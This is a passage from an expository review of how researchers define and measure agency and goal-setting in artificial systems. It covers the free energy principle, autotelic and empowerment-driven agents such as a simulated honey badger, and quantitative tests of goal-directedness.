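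Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept part of Kiefer's argument. They agree that both theories combine a pressure to explore with a pressure to survive, and that in their own theory the pressure to survive comes from terminal states. They claim that their theory has the advantage of not requiring anyone to specify preferred states. Moreno-Bote and colleagues likewise regard terminal states as limits the body imposes on behaviour, not as something the agent wants to avoid for its own sake.

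This is a reasonable reply for animals. A dead animal has no more choices, and its decay isn't something it does. But the reply relies on a distinction between what a system does and what happens to it, which is what a criterion of agency was supposed to provide. Kiefer concludes that survival enters the theory through an assumption that the agent is already separate from its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues would agree that this separation has to come first, and add that a living cell produces it by making its own membrane. In the simulations, the programmer draws the boundary and the agent can't lose it.

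### Does a pendulum minimise free energy?

Critics of the free energy principle object that it fits too many things. Consider a pendulum in still air, where collisions with air molecules keep it moving very slightly. According to statistical physics, the long-run probability of finding it in a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant. The surprise of that state is therefore

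−ln p = E/kT + constant.

If someone pushes the pendulum, friction gradually reduces its energy, and its surprise falls in proportion. It "prefers" to hang straight down in the same sense that a fish prefers to be in water.

One reply accepts that the free energy principle applies to pendulums. A speaker in *The Physics of Survival*, an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, compares it to the principle of least action in physics. He says both are mathematical truths that nobody would try to falsify. On this view, the free energy principle applying to pendulums is no more a problem than the law of gravity applying to birds. But because the free energy principle holds for everything that persists, we can't use it to determine which of those things are agents.

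The other reply is that only some systems plan. An active inference agent compares the expected free energy of several policies before choosing one, whereas a pendulum has no alternatives to compare. Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018, using a pair of coupled pendulums as their example of systems that minimise free energy without looking ahead. This criterion excludes the pendulum, provided that researchers look for forecasts in the system's mechanism and don't simply attribute them to it. But it leaves open whether the preferences of a system that does plan are its own. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's active inference agent planned its route to food, but it avoided starvation because they had assigned a low probability to having no energy.

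## What does it take to set a goal and not merely follow one?

An agent can plan well without being able to choose its own goals. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's active inference agent could work out a route to food, but it couldn't have decided to visit every square of the grid instead. People often adopt goals like this. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions a man who set out to park in every space of his supermarket's car park.

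"Setting a goal" may mean any of several abilities, all distinct from simply pursuing one. A thermostat *pursues a fixed goal*. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts with the dirtiest room *chooses among given goals*, since its owner has already listed the rooms. The man in the car park *generated a new goal*. Someone who has always taken up hobbies to impress other people *revises the standard* by which they choose goals when they decide that impressing people isn't worth the effort.

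### How an autotelic agent works

Engineers have worked most on choosing and generating goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020; final version 2022) surveys a research programme that grew out of developmental robotics, the attempt to build robots that learn as children do. Autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generate their own goals and learn to reach them.

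Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair,

g = (z, R),

where z is a description of the goal and R is a test that measures success. If a robot's goal is to move a block to the left edge of a table, z might be the coordinates of that spot. R might give 1 if the block is within a centimetre of it and 0 otherwise. The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It observes the state of the world.
2. It samples a goal from those it can represent.
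3. It acts, using a policy that depends on both the state and the goal.
4. It scores the result with the goal's own test.
5. It uses the scores to improve its policy.
6. It adjusts how likely it is to sample each goal next time.

The agent can also learn from failures by scoring them against other goals. If the robot knocks the block to the right edge by mistake, it has still learned something about how to get a block there.

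The agent could in principle learn every part of this loop, including the descriptions and the tests, but programmers usually supplied some of them. Colas and colleagues classified 27 systems. Programmers supplied both the descriptions and the tests in 12 of them, the agent learned only the descriptions in 9, and it learned both in just 6. Colas and colleagues call all 27 autotelic because they apply the word to any agent that selects its own goals.

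Even whether a program selects its own goals can depend on how someone describes it, with no change in how it runs. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, picks a balance between curiosity and game points before each round. Its designers treated this as a technical adjustment to the reward. Colas and colleagues observe that one can also treat the balance as a goal, which would make Agent57 autotelic if the part that picks the balance counts as part of the agent.

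### Practising where progress is fastest

An agent with many possible goals can waste most of its time on goals that are too easy or impossible. Many autotelic agents avoid this by favouring goals on which they are improving. If C(g) is the agent's probability of succeeding at goal g, its learning progress is the amount by which practice will raise C(g). The agent can't observe future improvement, so it uses recent change as a guide:

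LP(g) = |Cₜ(g) − Cₜ₋ₙ(g)|,

where t is the present and n is how far back the agent looks. Taking the absolute value means that the agent also returns to skills it is losing. Suppose a robot has five goals and divides its practice in proportion to learning progress.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 98% | 98% | 0 | 0% |
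| Stack two blocks | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 60% |
| Stack three blocks | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 10% |
| Open a drawer | 80% | 65% | 0.15 | 30% |
| Lift the table | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

An agent that followed these shares exactly would never find out that a goal it had given up on had become possible, so designers usually make it pick a goal at random some of the time. If the robot picks at random one time in five, stacking two blocks gets 52 per cent of its practice and lifting the table gets 4 per cent.

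An agent that favours goals of medium difficulty would spend a lot of time trying to predict coin tosses, because it would succeed half the time however much it practised. An agent that favours learning progress should avoid them, since its true progress would be zero, but it has to estimate that progress from a limited number of attempts. If it compares its last ten guesses with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by 0.18 on average through luck alone, so it can seem to be making progress. With 1,000 guesses in each group, the average difference falls to 0.02.

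An agent with very many goals can't attempt each of them a thousand times. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a small language model. One copy of the model acts, and another reads a goal and predicts whether the first will succeed. The second copy learns to treat similar goals alike, so practice on one goal also updates its predictions for similar ones.

MAGELLAN was tested in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where an agent can pick things up, grow plants and raise animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible. Growing a lion, for example, is impossible in a scene without water, because the agent must first grow a plant, which needs water. Only about 25 of the achievable goals involved carnivores. After 500,000 episodes of training, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach a 90 per cent success rate in every category without help from experts.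 A method that was given information in advance about which goals belonged together, and which were impossible, learned faster. For goals the agents had never tried, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average. A method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53, because it predicted failure on anything new.

Gaven and colleagues also cite several experiments in which people free to explore different activities used their own learning progress to choose between them. This makes learning progress a plausible account of how people choose. However, the researchers supplied all the goals in Little-Zoo, so MAGELLAN shows how well an agent can choose among given goals, not that it can generate new ones.

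### Inventing games

Most agents in Colas and colleagues' survey could only aim for results similar to those they had already seen. An exception was IMAGINE, an agent from 2020 that learned goals as sentences and recombined their parts. If such an agent knows "grasp the red block" and "push the blue ball", it can try "push the red block", even if it has never seen anyone do it.

People's goals are usually richer than this. Davidson and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program. A program might specify that the player first puts a bin on the bed, then earns a point each time a thrown ball comes to rest in the bin. The program can score a recording of someone playing. Each program is a more elaborate version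 of the test R in an autotelic agent's goal.

The games shared many parts. Davidson and colleagues found 126 distinct structures in the programs, and the five most common made up almost half of all uses. Another 63 appeared only once. The participants also relied on common sense about objects. For example, nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a generator of new games. They described each game by 89 features and learned a weight for each by comparing the human-made games with versions they had damaged at random. A game's score is the weighted sum of its features, and it measures how much the game resembles a human-made one. The generator makes random changes to existing games, sorts the results into categories, and keeps the highest-scoring game in each. Of 2,000 generated games, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human-made game. This is weak evidence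 of quality, because the generator was searching for high scores.

A better test came from 100 people who rated games without knowing where they came from. On a five-point scale, they rated generated games of the same general type as a human game 0.2 points less human-like than the human games, which is within the margin of error. Generated games of types that no participant had invented scored 1.4 points lower for human-likeness and 1.0 lower for fun. Davidson and colleagues describe the first group as indistinguishable from human games, but the true gap could be as large as 0.7 points, and the raters often disagreed with one another. The generator's own scores also favoured typical games, and raters found the higher-scoring games less creative.

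The generator produces goals that nobody had listed, although it builds them all from a language that Davidson and colleagues designed. That alone shouldn't count against it, since people also describe their new goals in a language they didn't invent. But the generator has no use for the games, because it never plays them and chooses between them only by how closely they resemble games people came up with. Davidson and colleagues suggest that future generators could also take learning progress, curiosity or empowerment into account, which would tie the choice of game to the agent that had to play it.

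### Asking a language model what to do

Language models are trained on text that describes an enormous number of human goals, so designers can prompt one to suggest a goal. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reviews several systems that do this. Voyager, which explores the video game Minecraft, uses a language model to propose its next task and saves the programs that work for reuse. In Project Sid, a simulated society, agents generate their own local goals, but designers supply the agents' personality traits and their community's aims.

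*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) gives an ordinary language-model agent a step in which it writes its own next task. The paper acknowledges that these goals always depend on the program and its instructions, even if the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". *Is this machine playing?* adds that the designers inserted the goal-writing step, so the agent sets itself a task because its program has reached that step.

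*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) comes closer to leaving the choice open. The researchers told agents built on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. But the same instructions described each agent as designed for continuous exploration and required it to choose what to explore, so the agents could pick any subject but had to pick one.

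Another possible objection is that a language model gets its sense of what is worth doing from text that people wrote. But children also get much of theirs from other people, and Colas and colleagues argue that autotelic agents should learn goals through contact with human society. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models, despite learning from human text, choose differently from people when directing their own learning.

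*OpenLife* (2026) classes most language-model agents as sophisticated automation because people define their tasks and judge the results. On this view, an autonomous agent would derive its standards from what it needs to persist.

### The Self-Preserving Agent

Thomas Ringstrom's *Reward is not Necessary* (2022) describes one way to derive an agent's goals from its needs. Its *Self-Preserving Agent* has no reward signal, but it has a simulated physiology in which some states are terminal. The agent predicts how pursuing each goal would affect its body and surroundings, then chooses the goals that would most increase its empowerment, meaning its influence over its own future observations.

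Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) developed the mathematics in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, using a simulated honey badger as an example. The badger loses water as it moves and must drink from a lake to stay alive. A locked door blocks a mountain pass, and the key is elsewhere on the map.

The badger's planner first calculates κ(x), the highest probability of reaching a goal from state x without breaking a constraint such as "don't die":

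κ(x) = maxₐ [f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ p(x′ | x, a) κ(x′)].

Here f₁ is the probability that action a achieves the goal at once without breaking a constraint, and f₂ is the probability that it neither achieves the goal nor breaks a constraint, so that the badger carries on. Suppose the lake is two steps away and each step has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal fall. Then κ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a completely safe path of 60 steps also exists, its κ is 1 and the badger will take it, because the planner considers speed only when two routes are equally safe. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that the method can be too cautious.

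The formula tells the badger how to reach a goal but not which goal to pursue. For that, the badger compares plans by their expected gain in empowerment,

E[𝓔(s after the plan) − 𝓔(s now)].

Suppose a thirsty badger can reliably bring about four different outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With a key it could bring about eight, for 3 bits. A drink would let it travel further and bring about six, for 2.58 bits. But if it goes for the key while thirsty, it has a 30 per cent chance of dying on the way, which would reduce its empowerment to zero.

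| Next goal | Expected gain in empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Fetch the key while thirsty | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.10 |
| Drink from the lake | 2.58 − 2 = 0.58 |

The badger drinks first because thirst limits what else it can do. Drinking becomes its goal without anyone giving it a reward for water or a set point for hydration.

Ringstrom and Schrater also calculated how much the key was worth in different parts of the map. When they measured empowerment over three single moves, the key made a difference only near the door, but over three whole goals, such as reaching a particular place, it was valuable everywhere. An agent that plans in terms of goals can therefore recognize the key's value while still far from the door.

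The Self-Preserving Agent combines the three computational ideas. It keeps its internal variables within viable limits, has a motive that doesn't come from an outside task, and selects its own goals. But the researchers built the model that specifies which actions change which variables, and therefore which goals are possible. They also gave the agent in their example, a honey badger, the task of bringing honey and flowers to a friend. Empowerment gives it a reason to do this only if the visit would increase what it can do afterwards.

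The claim to have dispensed with reward also needs qualifying. The badger's present empowerment is the same whichever plan it picks, so the plan with the largest gain is the one that leads to the highest expected empowerment. If someone assigned each final state a reward equal to its empowerment, an ordinary reward-maximising planner would choose the same plan. The badger's advantage is that it calculates these values from its own model of the world. When it learns that a key opens a door, the key becomes valuable without anyone having to change a reward function. Ringstrom and Schrater propose defining agency by this ability to work out what something means for one's own structure and treat that as a reason to act.

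The designers still have to choose how far ahead the agent measures its empowerment. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), which also derives self-preservation from empowerment, notes that short-term and long-term empowerment generally favour different actions. A badger that will die of thirst in 50 steps may have as much influence over the next three steps as a healthy badger. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten goals to choose from at each stage, there are 100 million possible eight-goal plans.

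### If a rule picks the goals, who picked the rule?

MAGELLAN selects goals by learning progress, and the Self-Preserving Agent selects them by empowerment, but researchers chose both rules. An agent that chose its own rule would need another rule to make that choice, and we could ask where that one came from. In their 2026 review, Moreno-Bote and colleagues call this regress the "homungoalus", after the homunculus, an imaginary little person inside the head whose own behaviour would need explaining.

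The proposed solution is a hierarchy with one permanent objective at the top, such as keeping future actions and states as varied as possible. The drives below it are temporary. An animal gets thirsty because a lack of water threatens its ability to keep moving. The drive produces a goal, such as walking to one of two nearby wells. Once the animal has drunk, the goal and the drive disappear, but the objective remains and will produce others. The regress stops because nothing above the objective has to select it.

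This solution works, but it isn't the only one. The regress shows that explanations in terms of goals have to stop somewhere, but not that they all stop in the same place. An animal might have hunger, thirst and curiosity with no higher goal, and act on whichever was strongest. Moreno-Bote and colleagues worry that something would then have to decide which drive was active. But a mechanism can select a drive without having a goal, just as a pair of scales tips toward the heavier object. A single objective does make for a simpler theory, with fewer reward functions for researchers to discover.

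A more serious objection is that the agent is given its objective. Moreno-Bote and colleagues contrast intrinsic motivation with extrinsic rewards, which they describe as fixed "by design or nature". Yet they define the intrinsic objective as "unique and immutable", so it is fixed too. If a torpedo doesn't set its own goals because a navy chose its target, an occupancy maximiser doesn't seem to either, because a programmer chose its objective.

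The natural reply is that organisms didn't choose their ultimate objectives either. No animal decided to care about food or freedom of movement, and none could have, since it would have needed an earlier standard to base the decision on. If agency required choosing one's ultimate objective, nothing would be an agent, so it is unfair to demand this of machines.

However, the same reply would also defend the thermostat. If neither organisms nor thermostats choose their objectives, the difference must lie in the goals those objectives produce. A thermostat's objective only ever produces one goal, while an animal's can produce a huge number of goals suited to situations that neither it nor its ancestors have met. The Self-Preserving Agent is in between by this measure, since it can find a use for a new key, but only in terms of variables it already represents.

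An objective given to an agent can still refer to that agent. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents create objectives using a higher-order objective defined in terms of their own features. His main example is the size of the errors an agent expects in its own predictions. Two agents with the same higher-order objective would then adopt different goals if they had learned different things.

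None of these agents can revise their own standard. An agent that seeks learning progress can't conclude that it has learned enough and would rather be useful. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) calls purposes that people supply from outside "proxy teleology", and argues that an autonomous system must be able to select the purpose that will replace its present one. The system can keep its present purpose, as long as it can reason about whether to change it. In the paper's mathematics, the system's structure determines which new purposes are admissible but not which of them it adopts, which leaves open how that choice is made. A random choice would hardly make the system autonomous, and a choice determined by a rule would start the regress again.

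An agent could use its present purpose as the rule for changing its goals. Someone might start running to impress a friend, come to care about their health, and later give up running because it is bad for their knees. They judged each change by the standards they had at the time, but may end up with none of the standards they started with. A machine could in principle do the same, and end up with a purpose that no designer gave it. Those who stress the biology of agency think that organisms' norms change in this open-ended way.

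If the top-level objective is immutable, such changes can only happen at lower levels. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for that view, because some starve themselves to death for a cause and so knowingly give up every future action and state that the objective is supposed to make them want.

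## How can an observer measure agency, and does the answer depend on the observer?

A hunger striker and a patient who has lost their appetite may both leave a meal untouched, but only the hunger striker does so to advance a cause. We can usually tell them apart by asking. A bacterium can't answer, and a robot's answer may only repeat what its designers wrote. Any criterion for agency therefore needs a way to determine whether a system meets it from the system's behaviour or workings.

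Most proposals start from Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we work out the result from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Someone playing a chess computer takes this stance when they expect it to capture an undefended queen, even if they know nothing about its circuits or program. Dennett holds that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

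Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, observes that people already take the intentional stance toward AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator wants to know what it was trying to do. Levine thinks agency comes in degrees, and calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough that both can be measured. Dennett's word "useful" isn't precise enough for that, so researchers have tried to replace it with a numerical measure.

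### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness, persistence through disturbances and plasticity across starting points, are the easiest to measure. The biologist Daniel McShea has worked on ways to measure both, partly with J. G. Lee.

*E. coli* is a convenient test case because it can't steer. It swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles into a random new direction. While the concentration of food is rising, it delays the next tumble. Since every tumble knocks the cell off course, an experimenter can measure persistence by filming cells and recording how far they get up the gradient over many tumbles. To measure plasticity, the experimenter can release cells in many places and count how many reach the food. Both measurements need a comparison with cells in water that has no gradient, because some cells will arrive by chance. If 80 cells in 100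 reach a spot within ten minutes when it has food, and 20 in 100 reach it when it doesn't, the gradient accounts for 60 of the 80.

Babcock and McShea describe a similar experiment on dung beetles in *Agency as Internal Control*. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung walks in a straight line away from the pile to escape its rivals, over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. If researchers fit it with a shield that hides the sky, it can't get away from the pile. The beetle's brain holds no map of the route, and polarised light from the sky keeps it on course.

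Babcock and McShea conclude that goal-directed things move within a larger field that guides them. The field is light for the beetle and gravity for a rock falling down a well. They accept that the rock is minimally goal-directed, which Nagel's marks also imply about the ball in the bowl. But they hold that the rock lacks agency because the field that guides it lies entirely outside it. They compare a swimmer whom a current drags out to sea with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move steadily away from the shore, but only the second swimmer's own wants direct the movement. On this account, a bacterium has some agency because it controls its flagella, while the rock controls no part of itself.

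An observer on a cliff might see no difference between the two swimmers' paths. Persistence and plasticity therefore measure goal-directedness, but finding agency requires some evidence about where the guidance comes from.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They divide systems into two kinds. A *device* follows a rule that links its inputs directly to its outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes whichever action serves it best. The observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under each kind of explanation, gives both equal odds at the start, and applies Bayes' theorem:

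P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer has in mind, and M_device is the same average over devices.

Suppose a creature on a grid takes ten steps in a straight line and reaches some food. At each step it has four possible moves, only one of which is the best way to the food. The observer considers 16 possible goals and assumes that a goal-seeker makes the best move 90 per cent of the time.

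| Explanation | Calculation | Probability of these ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random motion | (1/4)¹⁰ | 0.00000095 |
| Goal-seeker with one of 16 goals | 1/16 × 0.9¹⁰ | 0.022 |
| Device that always moves in one of four directions | 1/4 | 0.25 |

The ten steps favour a goal-seeker over random motion by about 23,000 to 1. But the same steps favour the fixed-direction device over the goal-seeker by about 11 to 1, because there are fewer such devices to choose from and they never make mistakes.

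The observer can distinguish between these explanations by moving the food to the creature's left. If the creature turns left, it isn't a fixed-direction device. If it carries straight on, the odds in favour of the fixed-direction device rise from 11 to 1 to about 340 to 1, because a goal-seeker would make that move only once in 30 times, with its 10 per cent error rate split equally among three wrong moves. A left turn wouldn't prove that the creature is an agent, though, because a device that always heads toward the strongest smell would also turn left.

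Orseau and colleagues average over all possible error rates instead of assuming one. The probability that a goal-seeker makes the best move ten times out of ten is then 1/11 instead of 0.35, and the odds favoring a goal-seeker over random motion fall to about 6,000 to 1.

They tested the method in a small maze with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Each device reacted to what was in the square ahead and to its last move, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules.

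| Behaviour | More probable explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Going in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

In work by Orseau and colleagues, a roundabout route to a balloon was better evidence of a goal than a direct route, because the balloon at the end of it was harder to reach. A creature that headed for one balloon and then switched goals looked like a device at first. The agent explanation became far more probable once the researchers allowed agents to switch goals.

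The result for random movement shows a weakness in the method, which has to divide all the probability between agents and devices even when neither explanation is good. Pure chance gives every sequence of 100 moves a probability of (1/4)¹⁰⁰, about 20 times higher than the device explanation gave the random movement.

The result also depends on which devices the observer includes. If the observer includes every possible computer program and treats shorter ones as more probable, every agent is also a device with a somewhat longer description, because a program can contain a goal and a planner for reaching it. If writing the planner took 30 bits, the odds in favour of "agent" could never exceed 2³⁰, or about a billion to 1, however long the observer watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run, which would make devices that plan less probable.

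They accept that the final probability is subjective, since it depends on what the observer already knows and how much computing the observer can do. Some cases are close for any observer. The thermostat's rule, for example, is about as simple as its goal. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, also reacts only to the current position, but like the chess program, it is far easier to describe by its goal.

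### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. The paper criticizes Orseau and colleagues' method using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Because the method uses only what a system actually does, it might count the rock as an agent that wants to stop the water. If somebody widened the pipe, a plumber who wanted to stop the water would fetch a bigger rock, but the rock itself would do nothing different, so it does not meet the paper's definition.

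Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the wrong way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three quarters of the time. Trying to go left becomes the better choice, again with a probability of 0.70. If the mouse switches to going left, it was choosing its action for the sake of the result.

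Further experiments can show which result the mouse cares about. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it wanted to be on the right only to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues also require that a system stop adapting when its actions have no effects. This excludes things that change along with their surroundings but not because of their own effects.

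The mouse has to know about each change. Kenton and colleagues assume that it learns over many trials, and that the experimenter records its behaviour once it has settled. For mice and people, this makes it harder for an observer to defend a claim about the subject's goal by attributing a false belief to the subject, as an observer could with the thermostat in the uninsulated house. It is less clear what would count as informing a bacterium, so if it fails to adapt, it may have no goal or may have had no way of learning that things had changed.

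Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every agent, decision and goal correctly under five assumptions:

- Agents respond optimally to every change.
- They don't switch between equally good policies for no reason.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- Each agent's decisions connect to its own goals, and separate agents don't share a goal.

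The proof is less impressive than it sounds, because the fourth assumption rules out false alarms by definition. The last assumption also fails in ordinary situations. If a person and a robot are working toward the same goal, the procedure treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent that affects its own payoff only by influencing another agent's decisions.

By this test, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler. The same applies to a program that has finished learning. Its fixed policy won't adapt, but training it again in a changed world would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that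 simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Biehl and Virgo leave the creation process out of their definition and apply their interpretation maps to the finished machine.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its idea of "functional agency" on the causal definition. Functional agency concerns how a system works, not whether it has experiences.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

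Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is the amount by which assuming the system has a goal improves an observer's predictions of its behaviour.

To calculate it, the observer needs to know how something with that goal would behave. Assuming perfect behaviour would be too strict, since people can pursue goals badly. The observer instead considers a range of policies, each as random as it can be for a given level of success. For a single choice, these policies pick each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the average utility of the action and β is a measure of competence. A β of zero means choosing at random, and a very large β means almost always making the best choice. The score is

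max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system really does.

Suppose a mouse that can see some cheese goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is a policy that also does so 80 per cent of the time, and the score is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, and so does any system whose actions can't affect the cheese. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out.

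A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. Those who prefer to call it negative goal-directedness can add a minus sign to the score.

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent had to walk along a cliff in the wind. The more random moves they added to the agent's policy, the lower it scored. Making the goal easier by expanding it from one square to two also lowered the best policy's score, from 37.8 to 21.4, because more policies would succeed and success was therefore weaker evidence of trying. They also had a program search for whichever goal best predicted the behaviour. With this method, the same change lowered the score only from 34.3 to 32.1, because the agent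 always went to the nearest goal square and a narrower goal than the official one still predicted its behaviour well.

They also prove that if a system's actions can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, the system must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An observer can therefore see signs of a plan without waiting for its distant results.

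In the earlier example, the creature that took ten straight steps to food gets the highest possible score whether it is a goal-seeker or a fixed-direction device, because the measure compares a goal only with random choice and either kind of creature would have made the best move every time. An observer can tell them apart by moving the food. If the food is on each of the four sides equally often, a fixed-direction device's first move will be right a quarter of the time, which is no better than chance, so its score for that move will be zero. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on circumstances as a limitation. They suggest calculating the score under interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, which might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that only happen to fit its behavior.

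The choice of what to measure matters even more. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. An observer can avoid this by considering only goals about the outside world, but may then overlook the system's actual goal. A low score therefore means only that the observer has not found evidence of agency.

The three methods give different results for thermostats. Orseau and colleagues' method gives no clear result. Kenton and colleagues' test counts a thermostat as an agent only if its designers are included in the system. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a thermostat that always makes the better choice between "on" and "off" scores 0.69 per decision, the same as a mouse that chooses perfectly.

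### Four choices the observer makes

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that disagreements like this are unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions into four, each of which an observer can apply only after making a choice. They call a complete set of these choices a reference frame.

| Condition | What the observer chooses | Example |
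|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What counts as part of it | A stick can be part of the person holding it or part of their surroundings |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables go into the causal model | Leaving out a decision can make its effects look like decisions |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees may "want" 20 degrees |
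| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives new outputs for new inputs, but the rule stays the same |

Kenton and colleagues had already accepted the second point, saying that what counts as a decision or a goal in their models depends on which other variables are included. MacDermott and colleagues add that the same mouse can be represented in a causal model with or without the extra variables that Kenton and colleagues' procedure relies on, and that the procedure finds an agent only when those variables are included.

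Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They haven't yet defined a frame mathematically or formally proved that agency depends on one, but their examples show that nobody can apply the four conditions without choosing something. This doesn't make every choice equally good. Agency can also depend on a frame and still be objective, although Kagan and colleagues object that on this view it would belong to the observer's perspective and could no longer be an objective feature of a system. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both. Similarly, everyone who compares the 16-goal seeker with random motion gets odds of 23,000 to 1.

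Physics has a rule for converting a speed in one frame into the speed in another, but no such rule exists for agency, which is a gap in the theory of frames.

### Can some frames be better than others?

Changing the boundary changes which system we are asking about, so "the thermostat is not an agent" and "the thermostat and its designers are an agent" can both be true, just as a lorry has different weights with and without its load. Abel and colleagues recognise that boundaries may be a special case, so they also base their argument on the other three conditions.

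Experiments can rule out some of the goals an observer might attribute to a system. Suppose somebody rewires the broken thermostat's heating system so that the command "20 degrees" heats the room to 25. A system with the goal of keeping the room at 20 would send a different command, but the broken thermostat sends the same one. Abel and colleagues joke that a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Attributing this goal to the rock doesn't help an observer predict anything that physics doesn't already predict, so the observer can drop it.

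Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. But usefulness varies between observers. Someone who could calculate the path of every molecule would never need to mention a goal. Knowing that a chess program's goal is to win would also be of little use to someone who couldn't work out good moves. Still, two observers with the same data and computing power should agree, so this dependence on the observer is no more of a problem than the dependence of speed on a frame of reference.

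Even then, the ranking would be incomplete. One frame is clearly better than another if it predicts at least as well in every experiment and takes no more work to use, but often neither frame meets that standard. "It always goes east" is simpler than "it goes to the food", but it predicts poorly once the food moves, and there is no fixed rule for how much simplicity to give up for accuracy. Observers can therefore agree that a goal is a poor way to describe the rock and still disagree about the thermostat.

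### Variables that the system makes for itself

Another response is to look for a frame that the system itself provides. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish the variables an observer uses to summarise a system from those the system uses to run itself. A cell contains an enormous number of molecules in changing arrangements, but its signalling network responds only to certain differences between those arrangements, and it does so whether or not anyone is observing.

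Horibe and Suzuki require a loop in which the system compresses its many small-scale details into a few large-scale variables, and those variables then constrain what the details do next. The large-scale state limits which of the physically possible changes occur, without adding any new physical force. For example, *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because oxygen has usually run out soon after warming. The temperature acts as a summary of the cell's prospects and changes its chemistry before the oxygen runs out.

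They then compare a range of systems:

| System | Compresses details | Large-scale state constrains details | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No agency |
| Program that learns to compress images | Yes | No | No agency |
| Steam-engine governor | No | Yes | No agency |
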